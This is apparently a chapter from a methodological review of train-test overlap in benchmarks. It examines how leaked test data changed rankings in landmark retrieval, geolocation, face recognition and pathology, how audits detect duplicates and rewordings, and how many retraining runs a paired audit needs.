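Leaked test images can help some methods more than others, and they don't help a method that never used them. Some methods memorise more or have more room to improve. Some also keep the training images and look up similar ones for each new picture, which makes a leaked image especially useful.

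Two studies report that removing overlap changed which method came first. One is about finding photographs of landmarks, and the other, which has much better controls, is about guessing where a photograph was taken.

### Landmark retrieval

In landmark retrieval, a network takes a query photograph of a building and ranks several thousand other photographs, ideally placing those of the same building first. The score on the two test sets, Revisited Oxford and Revisited Paris, is mean average precision, which is 100 when every correct photograph ranks above every wrong one.

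The overlap was already known in 2022, when Weinzaepfel, Lucas and colleagues pointed out in *Learning Super-Features for Image Retrieval* that the training set Google Landmarks v2 clean contains the Eiffel Tower, All Souls College and other landmarks from the queries. They compared only methods trained on a different dataset.

To measure the effect, Song and colleagues searched the training set for the closest matches to each query, used software to check whether details of the buildings lined up, and had three people inspect the results. They also checked landmarks with "Oxford" or "Paris" in their names. They found overlap for 38 Oxford and 36 Paris queries. They removed every photograph of the landmarks in those queries, which came to only 1,565 of the 1,580,470 training images. Almost half of the removed images showed the Eiffel Tower. The team then retrained five methods on the cleaned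 set, RGLDv2-clean. The table gives the scores on the medium-difficulty version of Revisited Oxford.

| Method | Original training set | Cleaned training set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 82.3 | 61.4 | −20.9 |
| SOLAR | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 |
| DOLG | 78.8 | 70.8 | −8.0 |
| GLAM | 78.6 | 72.2 | −6.4 |
| Baseline by Yokoo's team | 72.8 | 64.5 | −8.3 |

Token fell from first place to last, and GLAM rose from fourth to first. Song and colleagues conclude that overlap inflates some methods' scores more than others and so changes their ranking.

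#### Were the two columns comparable?

Song and colleagues write that they trained the methods on both versions of the dataset, but the scores for the original version appear to be previously published figures. The Token scores on Oxford match those its developers, Wu, Wang and colleagues, reported in *Learning Token-based Representation for Image Retrieval* (2021). The SOLAR scores match those from a rerun in the same paper. Song and colleagues' *Supplementary material for “On Train-Test Class Overlap and Detection for Image Retrieval”* also describes the original models as pre-trained.

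The original and retrained models therefore differ in more than their data. Token's developers used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times that of Song and colleagues, trained for 30 passes instead of 50, and chose the median of five runs. *DOLG* (2021) describes different settings again, including training on only 80% of the dataset. GLAM, which ranked first after the cleaning, is an earlier method by members of Song's team, so the shared settings may have suited it better than the other methods.

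The study also lacks a size-matched control, but this matters less because removing 0.1% of the images at random would probably change very little. Training each method on the full dataset with the new settings would have been more useful.

Token's drop looks too large for leakage alone. If only the 38 overlapping queries had suffered, their scores would have had to fall by 38 points on average. Wu and colleagues found that Token's special components added 5.3 points to a plain network, yet the retrained Token scored 3 points below the simple baseline. Those components may help only with familiar landmarks, but a badly tuned training run would explain the result just as well.

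The results for Paris contain apparent copying errors. Song's table gives Token's original medium-difficulty score as 75.6, but Token's developers report 89.34. Their paper gives 75.64 for a different test, Oxford with a million unrelated pictures added. The retrained SOLAR's Paris scores are identical to the baseline's, and another table in Song's paper gives 80.3 instead of 84.1. These errors make the table's averages across benchmarks unreliable. With both figures corrected, the order on medium-difficulty Paris reverses completely after retraining, with Token falling from first to last and the baseline rising from last to first. The change in training settings affects this comparison too.

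#### Better evidence from the supplement

The supplement reports separate scores for landmarks with and without overlap for SOLAR, DOLG and GLAM. A change in training settings should affect both groups about equally, so the landmarks without overlap can serve as a control. On medium-difficulty Oxford, scores on the overlapping landmarks fell by 7.1 points for SOLAR, 6.7 for DOLG and 4.3 for GLAM. On the other landmarks, SOLAR gained 0.2 points, while DOLG lost 1.6 and GLAM lost 1.2. Subtracting the second change from the first puts the effect of overlap at 7.3 points for SOLAR, 5.1 for DOLG and 3.1 for GLAM.

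Since 54% of the Oxford queries overlap, these effects would inflate the total score by about 4.0 points for SOLAR and 1.7 for GLAM. The difference of 2.3 points is more than SOLAR's original lead of 1.1, so GLAM would move ahead, but only by about a point. When Weinzaepfel and colleagues trained their own method five times, its scores on this benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If SOLAR and GLAM vary as much, the difference between single runs of each would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so GLAM's lead could easily be luck.

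Overlap probably helped some methods more than others, and may have changed the order of those that were already close. The supplement does not give separate scores for Token, so its fall from first to last remains unexplained.

### Guessing where a photograph was taken

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, avoided most of these problems. They studied geolocation, guessing where a photograph was taken. Their main benchmark, OpenStreetView-5M (OSV-5M), consists of street-level images that people uploaded to the site Mapillary.

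The benchmark's makers kept every test image at least 1 km from the nearest training image and never split a continuous sequence of images between the two sets. But 98.24% of the test images came from photographers (in practice, upload accounts) who also had images in the training set. The figure was still 87% among test images at least 100 km from any training image. Pictures from one photographer often share a camera, a style and a region, so a method can guess a picture's location by recognising who took it.

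#### The experiment

Jiang and colleagues made a source-disjoint split by photographer, keeping the 1 km rule and nearly the same mix of countries. The new training set had 4.02 million images, 82% as many as the official one. As a control, they drew the same number of images at random from the official training set. They then compared methods on 126,972 official test images that were also in the new test set.

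The researchers retrained only two of the eleven methods, PLONK and the QuadTree classifier. PLONK learns how likely each location is for a given picture, and the classifier divides the map into cells and picks one. Both use an existing network to turn pictures into embeddings. They left that network unchanged, so any exposure it had to the test images remains.

Four other methods look up similar images in a database, and for these the team replaced the database but kept the weights. This can leave some leakage if the weights were trained on images by the same photographers, but the released weights of three of these methods (G3, GeoRanker and GeoSearch) were trained on Flickr photographs, not on OSV-5M. The remaining five methods did not use the OSV-5M training set. One is GLOBE, which was trained for geolocation on other data, and the other four are general vision-language models with no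 special training for geolocation.

PLONK predicted the right country for 73.17% of the images with the control training set and 46.55% with the source-disjoint one. Nearest-neighbour retrieval, which copies the location of the most similar database image, fell from 69.58% to 42.38%, and the QuadTree classifier fell from 59.25% to 20.25%. Switching from the official training set to the control changed scores by at most 1.24 points, so having less data explains almost none of the drop.

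Predictions for images by the same photographer tend to be right or wrong together, so the test set is less informative than its size suggests. The team therefore used a bootstrap over photographers. They drew photographers at random from the test set, allowing repeats, kept all of each photographer's images, and recalculated the scores. They did this 10,000 times, and in the middle 95% of results PLONK lost between 22.8 and 30.4 points. This interval leaves out variation between training runs, which the team does not report but which is unlikely to be anywhere near 26 points.

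#### The new ranking

Some of the methods take a lot of compute, so the team compared all eleven on a sample of 5,000 test images. The table gives each method's country accuracy, with its rank in brackets.

| Method | What the team changed | Official data | Source-disjoint data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK | Retrained | 73.62% (1) | 46.92% (4) |
| GeoRanker | Database | 70.78% (2) | 47.82% (3) |
| Nearest-neighbour retrieval | Database | 70.74% (3) | 42.38% (6) |
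| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Nothing | 66.42% (4) | 66.42% (1) |
| QuadTree classifier | Retrained | 60.44% (5) | 20.22% (11) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Nothing | 57.90% (6) | 57.90% (2) |
| G3 | Database | 56.58% (7) | 41.12% (7) |
| GeoSearch | Database | 49.86% (8) | 36.38% (9) |
| GLOBE | Nothing | 44.82% (9) | 44.82% (5) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Nothing | 38.32% (10) | 38.32% (8) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Nothing | 34.88% (11) | 34.88% (10) |

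Two general vision-language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, rose to first and second place, though their own scores did not change. PLONK had led Gemini by 7.2 points and now trailed it by 19.5 (95% interval 16.3 to 22.9). Some smaller moves are less certain. For example, GeoRanker passed PLONK by less than a point.

#### Missing places or missing photographers?

Removing photographers leaves some map cells without training images, and a method might fail there because it has never trained on the area. Jiang and colleagues therefore looked only at the 95,303 test images in cells that still had training images. On these, PLONK still lost 24.8 points, nearest-neighbour retrieval 25.4 and the QuadTree classifier 36.2. This check is fairly crude, because a cell that lost hundreds of images and kept one still counts as covered.

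Nearest-neighbour retrieval gives stronger evidence. With the official database, the closest match often came from the same photographer as the test image. The team replaced these matches with the closest match from any other photographer, which changed the result for 62,915 images. Country accuracy on those images fell from 93% to 48%. For 71% of them, the database still held another photographer's picture taken within 50 km, but the method retrieved one for only 3%.

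The team also tested the three methods on 77,148 official test images whose photographers still had photos in the new training set. On these images, the methods scored 0.3 to 2.0 points higher with the new training set than with the control set, so the new set was not worse in general.

#### The same reversal without changing the data

On a second benchmark, YFCC4k, the team measured the share of guesses within 1 km of the true location. The test photographs and the database that GeoRanker searches both come from Flickr, and the database contained 467 of the 4,536 test photographs. For the control, the team removed these copies and enough random images to match the size of the source-disjoint database. GeoRanker's score fell from 32.65% to 25.07%, just above Gemini's 24.34%. Removing all of the test photographers' images lowered it to 12.13%, behind both Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol. The copies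 probably accounted for most of GeoRanker's original lead, but removing only them would have left it in first place.

On YFCC4k, the order of Gemini and GeoRanker reverses at 1 km but not at 200 km or 750 km, where Gemini was already slightly ahead with the original database.

Jiang and colleagues then excluded the 467 copied photographs, left the database unchanged, and split the remaining test images by whether their photographers were in the database. GeoRanker led Gemini by 6.35 points on the 2,644 images whose photographers were in the database and trailed it by 9.47 points on the other 1,425. The two gaps differ by 15.8 points, with a 95% interval from 12.7 to 19.0.

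Gemini controls for difficulty in this comparison because it does not search the database. The result also roughly agrees with the experiment that changed the database, in which removing the photographers lowered GeoRanker's score by 12.9 points over the whole test set, or about 19 points on the images whose photographers had been in the database. A team that only wanted to know whether the ranking depended on familiar photographers could have found out from the stored answers.

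#### Are the new leaders clean?

Nobody outside Google and OpenAI can check whether Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol were trained on the test photographs. Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of memorised coordinates and found that each model placed only about 0.5% of the YFCC4k photographs within 10 m of the true location, compared with 14% for G3, whose database contained some of those photographs. This makes widespread recall of exact coordinates unlikely. But a model could have learned a photograph's country or city from a caption without learning its coordinates, which this check would not detect.

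The vision-language models had another advantage on OSV-5M. In 274 of the 5,000 sampled images, the GPS coordinates appear as text, which these models can read. If Gemini got the country right in all 274, its accuracy on the rest was 64.5%, compared with 66.4% overall. That 1.9-point difference is small compared with its lead of more than 18 points over the best specialised method.

The team removed leakage only for the specialised methods, so the general models' lead on the source-disjoint data could be too large. The ranking on that data is better evidence of how the specialised methods handle new photographers than of exactly how far ahead the general models are.

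### When the order holds

If leakage did not lower the rival's score, the leader's true lead is at least its reported lead minus the inflation in its own score, which cannot exceed p(1 − E0). Leakage therefore cannot have changed the winner when the reported lead is larger than this ceiling. For a strong network on CIFAR-10, the ceiling is only about 0.15 points, which fits the near-identical rankings on CIFAR and ciFAIR. It is even lower for Woo and colleagues, whose test data had hardly any overlap. On OSV-5M, where nearly every test image shares a photographer with the training data, the ceiling is so high that it rules out almost no changes in ranking.

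High overlap does not always change a ranking much, because similar methods may gain by similar amounts. In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested this with six methods for judging whether two photographs show the same person. They found that 47% of the people in LFW, a standard test set, were also in a popular training set. They trained each method once without these people and once with them, removing a similar number of other people from the second version to keep the sizes about the same. All six methods used the same network and settings.

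Overlap raised accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 points, averaged over LFW and two harder tests with the same people. AdaFace led CosFace by 0.02 points without overlap, and CosFace led by 0.01 with it. Both leads amount to a few pairs of photographs out of about 18,000, so the experiment does not show that either method is better, with or without overlap.

Scores close to 100% can hide unequal gains from overlap. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test of face recognition. They set each system to wrongly match at most one in a million pairs of different people, then counted how often it rejected two pictures of the same person. When they removed from the test everyone who also appeared in the training data, one model's rejection rate rose 13.9-fold. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. The apparent lead of the team's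 own model over a public one shrank by half, so overlap had inflated the two models' results unequally, but the team did not report a change in which came first. The exact figures are uncertain because the benchmark provides only about 2.7 million effectively independent comparisons at this setting, enough for about three false matches.

An average can also conceal different effects on different methods. In the Bhopal laser scans, Chauhan and colleagues found almost no change overall, but the results for fully trained networks and linear probes moved in opposite directions.

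The large ranking reversals in geolocation came from comparing methods that relied on the training photographs to very different degrees. General models that did not use these photographs were compared with specialised ones that had trained on them or searched them for every answer. Scores for methods that used the same training photographs could still be inflated by different amounts. The QuadTree classifier was 10.6 points ahead of GeoSearch with the official data, but 16.2 points behind when the training and test sets had different photographers.

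## What counts as overlap, and can an audit find it?

OSV-5M separates its training and test photographs by distance but not by photographer, so it passes an overlap test based on distance and fails one based on photographer. An overlap rate therefore means little until the auditor defines a match. The rate also depends on how many of the matches the search found.

### From the same file to the same kind of task

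The table lists what the training data may contain, starting with the closest relation to a test item.

| In the training data | Example | What a good score can still show |
|---|---|---|
| The same file | A web photograph that went into both sets | That the model can recall it |
| A near duplicate | The same photograph, cropped or recompressed | That recall survives the alteration |
| Another picture of the same object or patient | The next slice of the same brain scan | That the model recognises known objects or patients in new pictures |
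| Another picture from the same source | A different patient's scan from the same hospital | That the model works at that hospital |
| A rewording of the same question | An exam question translated into German | That the model does not depend on the exact wording |
| Something of the same kind | Another sketch of a violin | That the model can do this kind of task |

Even when two images are very similar, it can be unclear whether they count as duplicates. *Déjà Vu* (2018), a study of what image networks memorise, treats identical files as unambiguous duplicates and holds that re-encoded, resized and slightly cropped pictures should count too. It calls cases with larger changes "less obvious", such as two photographs of the same painting or consecutive frames of a video.

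*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts earlier exposure as contamination only if it lets the model reach its score without using the ability the score is supposed to measure. A museum app that identifies paintings in its own collection should have trained on photographs of those paintings, so a second photograph of one of them is a fair test of the app, but not of whether a model can identify the painter of an unfamiliar picture. Even exact copies are harmless when the only task is to find known images, as in a search for stolen photographs.

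Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own scans and will use it only on its own future patients. It can fairly test the model on scans from the same machines, but it has to make sure no patient is in both the training and test sets, because the future patients will be new. A company that wants to sell the same model to other hospitals also has to test it on scans from hospitals that aren't in the training set.

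Angulo and colleagues also ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. It would have prevented exposure through reworded or translated test questions. But some benchmark makers write their questions from published documents, such as case reports of genetic diseases, and a model can learn the answers from those reports even if the questions are kept private.

Such categories are easier to define than to apply. When two outside coders used the scheme on 29 documents about model evaluations, their median agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about when a category applied and much less about what the documents contained.

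#### Rewordings and lookalikes

The best evidence on the two loosest relations comes from language models. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) took Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public, and trained it further on material related to half of a benchmark's questions, then tested it on both halves. The material was exact copies, rewordings with the same content, or existing training texts that merely had similar embeddings.

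On MBPP, the set of short programming tasks, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the tasks used in training and by 2 points on the others. Training on rewordings raised it by 9 and 7 points, respectively. On MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, copies and rewordings each raised accuracy by about 20 points, both on the half used in training and on the half left out. Texts that only looked similar barely raised accuracy on either benchmark.

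A reworded question can therefore leak nearly as much as a copy, though not always. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewordings barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones made Olmo worse. Some of the gains may also have come from worked solutions written by a stronger model, which the team added to the questions.

On MuSR, scores on the seen and unseen halves rose by the same amount, so an auditor comparing them would have found no gap and missed a 20-point rise. Whether that rise counts as inflation again depends on what the score is used to claim. The gain did not carry over to a related benchmark of detective puzzles, so it is weak evidence of better reasoning in general, but it is a real improvement for someone who wants a model for MuSR-like problems.

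Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call deliberate practice of this sort "training on the test task". They do not regard it as malpractice, but it distorts comparisons between models. One family of models can look better than another simply because its developers trained it more on that kind of question.

### Pathology, where patients and hospitals both leak

Medical researchers discovered these levels roughly one at a time. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from single slices of brain scans. When they split the data by slice, so that one person's slices fell in both the training and test sets, accuracy was about 30 to 55 points higher than when they split by patient. They then gave one dataset random labels, which left nothing to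 learn about disease. With the split by slice, the networks still scored about 96% because they had learned to recognise the patients. With the split by patient, they scored about 50%, the rate of guessing.

Pathologists work with whole-slide images, which are microscope scans of tissue so large that software cuts each one into thousands of tiles. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar history in pathology. Bussola and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy could be up to 41 points too high when tiles from the same patient were in both the training and test sets. Howard and colleagues (2021) showed that networks can identify a slide's hospital from differences in staining and scanning, and proposed splits that keep all slides from a hospital in the same set.

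Zhang and colleagues checked both levels for models that answer questions about slides. Most of the training sets and benchmarks in this field draw on one public collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas, where each slide's barcode identifies the hospital, the patient (or "case") and the slide. The team could match barcodes instead of searching for similar images. They calculated two rates:

case overlap = test patients who also have slides in the training data / all test patients

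site overlap = test hospitals that also supplied training slides / all test hospitals

Case overlap was often very high. The training set of the WSI-Bench dataset includes 83% of the patients in its own test set, 92% of those in the SlideBench benchmark, and all of those in the test set of another benchmark, WSI-VQA. Other pairs of datasets appear to share no patients but do share hospitals.

| Training data | Test data | Case overlap | Site overlap |
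|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-VQA | WSI-VQA | 0% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction++ | SlideBench | 0% | 85.5% |
| SlideInstruction++ | WSI-VQA | 66.3% | 94.7% |
| SlideInstruction+ | SlideBench | 0% | 11.0% |

WSI-VQA's makers had separated the patients correctly, but not the hospitals.

Having training and test slides from the same hospital can raise a score only if the model can tell hospitals apart. To test this, the team trained simple classifiers on slide embeddings from two existing networks, CONCH and TITAN. Given one slide from a particular hospital and one from another, the classifiers picked the right one about 96% of the time with CONCH and 98% with TITAN. They also named the correct patient for 14% and 20% of the slides, 45 and 65 times the rate of guessing. The classifiers may have recognised hospitals by tumour type rather than by stain and scanner, since a hospital might have supplied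 mostly one kind of tumour. The results also don't prove that the question-answering models use this information.

#### How much did it raise the scores?

Zhang and colleagues ran a published model, WSI-LLaVA, on SlideBench and compared its accuracy on questions about patients in its training data with its accuracy on questions about other patients. The table gives the share of correct answers and the number of questions.

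| Questions | Patient in training data | Patient not in training data | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 |
| Diagnosis | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 |
| Uterine cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 |
| Uterine and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 |

The team concedes that these gaps are imprecise, but treats the agreement of four independent groups as a reliable sign. The groups do not look independent, because the last row includes the uterine-cancer questions and probably consists of the microscopy and diagnosis questions sorted differently. The 14 clean microscopy questions and 44 clean diagnosis questions add up to exactly the 58 in that row. Without the uterine-cancer questions, only the colon-cancer ones remain in the last row, and the model got about 64% of those right whether or not they were clean.

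With 58 clean questions, the 3.8-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. One more correct answer among the 14 clean microscopy questions would have nearly closed the largest gap in the table. These figures are consistent with either no inflation or substantial inflation.

Comparing published scores does not help much either. The two best models on SlideBench, which scored 89.6% and 82.5%, had both trained on 92% of its patients. But SlideChat scored 81.2% with no case overlap, and PathGen-LLaVA scored 46.5% with 94% case overlap.

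The overlap in pathology is certain, but its effect on these models remains unmeasured. This is especially true of overlap between hospitals, because the comparison above covers only patients. Measuring the hospital effect would require splitting the data by hospital, like the split by photographer in geolocation, and retraining the models. For models that have already trained on most of the Atlas, Zhang and colleagues recommend new test slides from hospitals that supplied none of the training data.

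### What a search misses

Most images have no unique identifier, so auditors have to search for copies by visual similarity. A similarity threshold loose enough to catch most altered copies also produces false alarms. Comparing 50,000 test images with 400 million training images involves 20 trillion pairs, so even if the search wrongly matched only one unrelated pair in a billion, it would produce 20,000 false alarms.

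Someone then has to inspect the flagged images. *Reversible Column Networks* (2022), which introduces an image network trained partly on web pictures, describes a search that flagged more than 10,000 images as possible copies of ImageNet test images. Inspection confirmed about 1,200 duplicates. Leaving them in the training data raised ImageNet accuracy by less than 0.1%. The team attributes the small gain to the duplicates having leaked without their true labels.

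#### Duplicates left in a cleaned benchmark

Inspection can remove false alarms, but it can't find duplicates that the search missed. CIFAR-10 is about the easiest case, with only 60,000 tiny images, yet researchers still disagree on how many duplicates it has. Barz and Denzler noted that Recht and colleagues had put the share at 8% of the test images, more than twice Barz and Denzler's own figure. They also wrote that no effective automatic method existed for filtering out near duplicates.

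Their cleaned version, ciFAIR-10, still contained duplicates. *Watertight Data Splits*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory poster by Christin Whitton, reports a new search that found more than 190 further test images with duplicates in the training set. This raised the known total for CIFAR-10 by 68%, from 286 to 482. In ciFAIR-100 the search found a few dozen more, an increase of 4%. Some of these may have been further down the list than Barz and Denzler's annotator went, and Whitton may also have counted looser matches.

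The leftover duplicates hardly affect the results on ciFAIR-10. They make up about 2% of the test set, so if a network would get 95% of them right anyway, they can raise its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Whitton's new test set, ciFAIRer, replaces them.

Whitton tried eight measures of similarity, from perceptual hashes to statistical tests, and none found all the duplicates without errors. Whitton then decided to train a network to judge whether two images match, but 482 examples were too few, so Whitton made 4,000 artificial duplicates by altering images.

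Artificial duplicates are also the usual way to estimate a search's recall, the share of copies it finds, since nobody can list all the real copies among hundreds of millions of images. The DataComp team used this method. Such a test measures recall for crops, rotations and any other changes its designers thought of. It provides little evidence about recall for a second photograph of the same object or another scan of the same patient, because image-editing software can't make those from the first picture.

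#### The choice of embedding

The choice of network affects both how many altered copies a search finds and whether it matches slides from different patients. In the pathology data, slides from different patients at the same hospital had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with CONCH and 0.74 with TITAN. At a threshold of 0.8, a typical such pair would count as a match with CONCH but not with TITAN.

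Text searches have the same problem. Developers usually look for runs of identical words, and this method misses most rewordings. Olmo 3's developers had already removed test data by the standard methods when Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to search all of the model's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data. They had a language model judge whether the texts closest to each test problem posed the same task. Among the 100 closest texts, they found at least one rewording for every MBPP task and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. When they looked only at the closest text, the CodeForces figure was 28%.

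Many of these rewordings were probably written independently of the benchmark. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain a function that does so. A wider search finds more overlap partly because it also matches texts that few people would call leaked.

### What secrecy prevents

All of this requires access to the training data or at least a list of what was in it. Without either, an outsider cannot calculate an overlap rate, divide the test items into seen and unseen, or build a cleaned training set.

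In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined one leading language model from each of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. Nine developers gave enough information to judge the overlap, four by releasing their training data and five by publishing a method and results. The standard was lenient, since the team did not assess the quality of the methods.

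OpenAI was among the nine, for GPT-4, although it had also claimed that the model's Codeforces score was free of contamination. Others later found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. Even if the newer problems were harder, that would not easily explain a drop from 100% to zero.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a later count, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests. This result can't be compared directly with the nine developers that passed the earlier count, because the index uses different criteria and did not cover the four developers that had released their data. But Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Writer passed the earlier count and failed this one.

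Outsiders without access to the training data can still test the model for leakage. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that some publicly available base models (models with only general pretraining) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input, with cases across 20 benchmarks. Giving the models no credit for the leaked questions lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. This overcorrects because it assumes that the models would have got all of those questions wrong without exposure (E0 = 0 in the notation used here). The drop in score is therefore more useful as an upper limit on the inflation than as an estimate.

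A model that recites a test question has almost certainly trained on it, but a model can also train on a question without reciting it. Tests that infer leakage from a model's behaviour alone are especially unreliable for reasoning models, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*.

#### Reworded exam questions in open data

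When training data is public, outsiders can check it for test questions. In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, a language model for German and English, along with its training data. One part of the data, QA-base, was meant to contain reworded training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, which would give the model practice on the test task. Shortly after the release, outsiders found reworded test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, in English and in machine-translated German.

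The developers, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), confirmed it in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. They explain that GPQA has no training questions, but its makers published all of it as one file set, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default, and the consortium's software selected data by that label. They write that checking the label "was our responsibility". When they checked the rest of QA-base, they found that the same mistake had let in three more benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

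Their own monitoring had not revealed the problem. In the later phase of training that included QA-base, the score on the hardest GPQA questions rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. That looked normal next to gains of 18 points on a programming benchmark and 9 on a science and mathematics benchmark. The 11-point rise does not measure the inflation, because the model was also learning from a great deal of other material.

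Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results and recalculated the averages for all the models they had compared. They also published a corrected QA-base. They now check each benchmark's files against a list based on its original publication, which would have caught this mistake. They have also added a search for runs of words shared with their test questions, but this would have been less likely to catch it because the questions had been reworded.

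The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that project members see the episode as proof that openness works, because nobody outside could have found the problem in closed data. They have a point, and Spiesberger and colleagues likewise found exact copies of 70% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles in the public data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. But the GPQA leak was found only after Soofi S was finished, and finding it did not show how many points it added to the model's score. The consortium could still find out, because the reworded questions were used only in roughly the last quarter of training. It could go back to a version of the model saved before then and repeat only that part without them.

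## What does a paired audit cost, and how many runs does it need?

The smallest retraining audit compares one original model with one cleaned model. An audit that covers several methods and benchmarks, or has to detect a small effect, can need a hundred runs or more.

### Counting the runs

Suppose an auditor wants to know how leakage affects M methods on B benchmarks and repeats every training run with s seeds. Each method needs one original model per seed. If the auditor cleans the data separately for each benchmark, each method also needs a cleaned model and a size-matched control per benchmark and seed. In total,

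runs = M × s × (1 + 2B)

Three methods, six benchmarks and three seeds need 3 × 3 × 13 = 117 runs.

If each run takes eight GPUs (the processors used to train networks) four days, it uses 768 GPU-hours. That is roughly the scale of the CLIP retraining study, in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one model per condition.

| Design | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Clean for each benchmark separately, with a control for each | 117 | 89,856 |
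| Clean for each benchmark separately, with one shared control | 72 | 55,296 |
| Clean for all six benchmarks at once, with one control | 27 | 20,736 |

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the largest design would cost about $180,000 and take 468 days on a single eight-GPU machine. The smallest would cost about $41,000 and take 108 days.

Sharing one control across benchmarks saves 45 runs and makes the audit only slightly less rigorous. In the CLIP study, cleaning removed between 0.07% and 4% of the training images, depending on the benchmark. If a model trained without a random 4% of the images scores as well as the original, removing a random 0.07% is unlikely to change the score.

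Cleaning for all six benchmarks at once saves far more, but the auditor can no longer tell which benchmark's images caused a drop. If accuracy on the sketches falls by two points, the cause may be the missing copies of sketches, or it may be related pictures that were removed because they matched another benchmark. Even if the auditor removes only copies, removing one benchmark's copies can lower accuracy on another. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) briefly trained a language model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and its accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points. Joint cleaning is still good enough for checking whether a ranking holds without any of the leaks.

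### How small a difference can the audit detect?

The difference between an original and a cleaned model depends partly on which images are in the test set, which seeds the auditor used, and how many independent sources the images came from. Each adds uncertainty, but more runs reduce only the uncertainty from the seeds.

#### Test images

When two models label the same images, only the images on which exactly one of them is right affect the difference. Let a be the number that only the original model gets right, b the number that only the cleaned model gets right, and n the size of the test set. Then

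difference = (a − b) / n

standard error = √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, the original model gets 225 right that the cleaned model gets wrong, and the cleaned model gets 175 right that the original gets wrong. The original model's accuracy is then 0.5 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 points, so the original model is probably better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

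Testing both models on the same images greatly reduces the standard error of the difference in their accuracy. If the auditor instead tested two models with about 80% accuracy on separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error would be 0.57 points. Reducing it to 0.2 points would take eight times as many images.

The auditor can often get an even more precise estimate by comparing the models only on the leaked images. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 test images leaked, and of these, only the original model classifies 40 correctly and only the cleaned model classifies another 10 correctly. If removing the copies did not affect results on the other 9,700 images, any disagreements there are noise, and the auditor can leave them out. The estimated inflation is then 30 images in 10,000, or 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.07 points.

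#### Seeds

These standard errors describe how much the result would vary with a different set of test images, but not how much it would vary if the auditor retrained both models with new seeds.

Suppose scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The difference between two independently trained models then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42 points. With k pairs of models, the 95% interval for the average difference is

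± 1.96 × 0.42 / √k

An auditor needs about 18 pairs of runs to reduce the uncertainty to ±0.2 points, or 20 if the same runs must also be used to estimate the variation between seeds. For one method and one benchmark, 18 pairs require 36 runs and 27,648 GPU-hours, excluding controls. The full design, with three methods, six benchmarks and 18 seeds, would take 702 runs and about 539,000 GPU-hours.

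The three seeds in the 117-run design give an interval of about ±0.5 points, which is narrow enough to detect an inflation of 5 points but not one of 0.2. If seeds vary this little, a single pair gives ±0.8 points, which is precise enough for the 5.4-point drop on sketches in the CLIP study. Scores in landmark retrieval are much noisier. Weinzaepfel and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs, so an interval of ±0.2 would take 70 pairs.

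The audit needs fewer pairs if the two models in each pair share their random choices and their scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 0.5 between their scores reduces the number of pairs needed from 18 to 9. To make the models share these choices, the auditor should start both from the same weights and show them the same data in the same order, with a random new image in place of each removed one. These replacements also keep the training sets the same size, so the experiment no longer needs a size-matched control.

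#### Sources

Both calculations treat the test images as independent, but a model tends to get pictures by the same photographer right or wrong together. When n images come in groups of g, and the results within a group have a correlation of r, the test set is only as informative as

n / (1 + (g − 1)r)

independent images. For example, 10,000 images from 500 photographers, 20 from each, with a correlation of 0.2, are worth about 2,100 independent ones. The standard error in the first example then rises from 0.2 to 0.44 points, and the 0.5-point difference could easily be chance.

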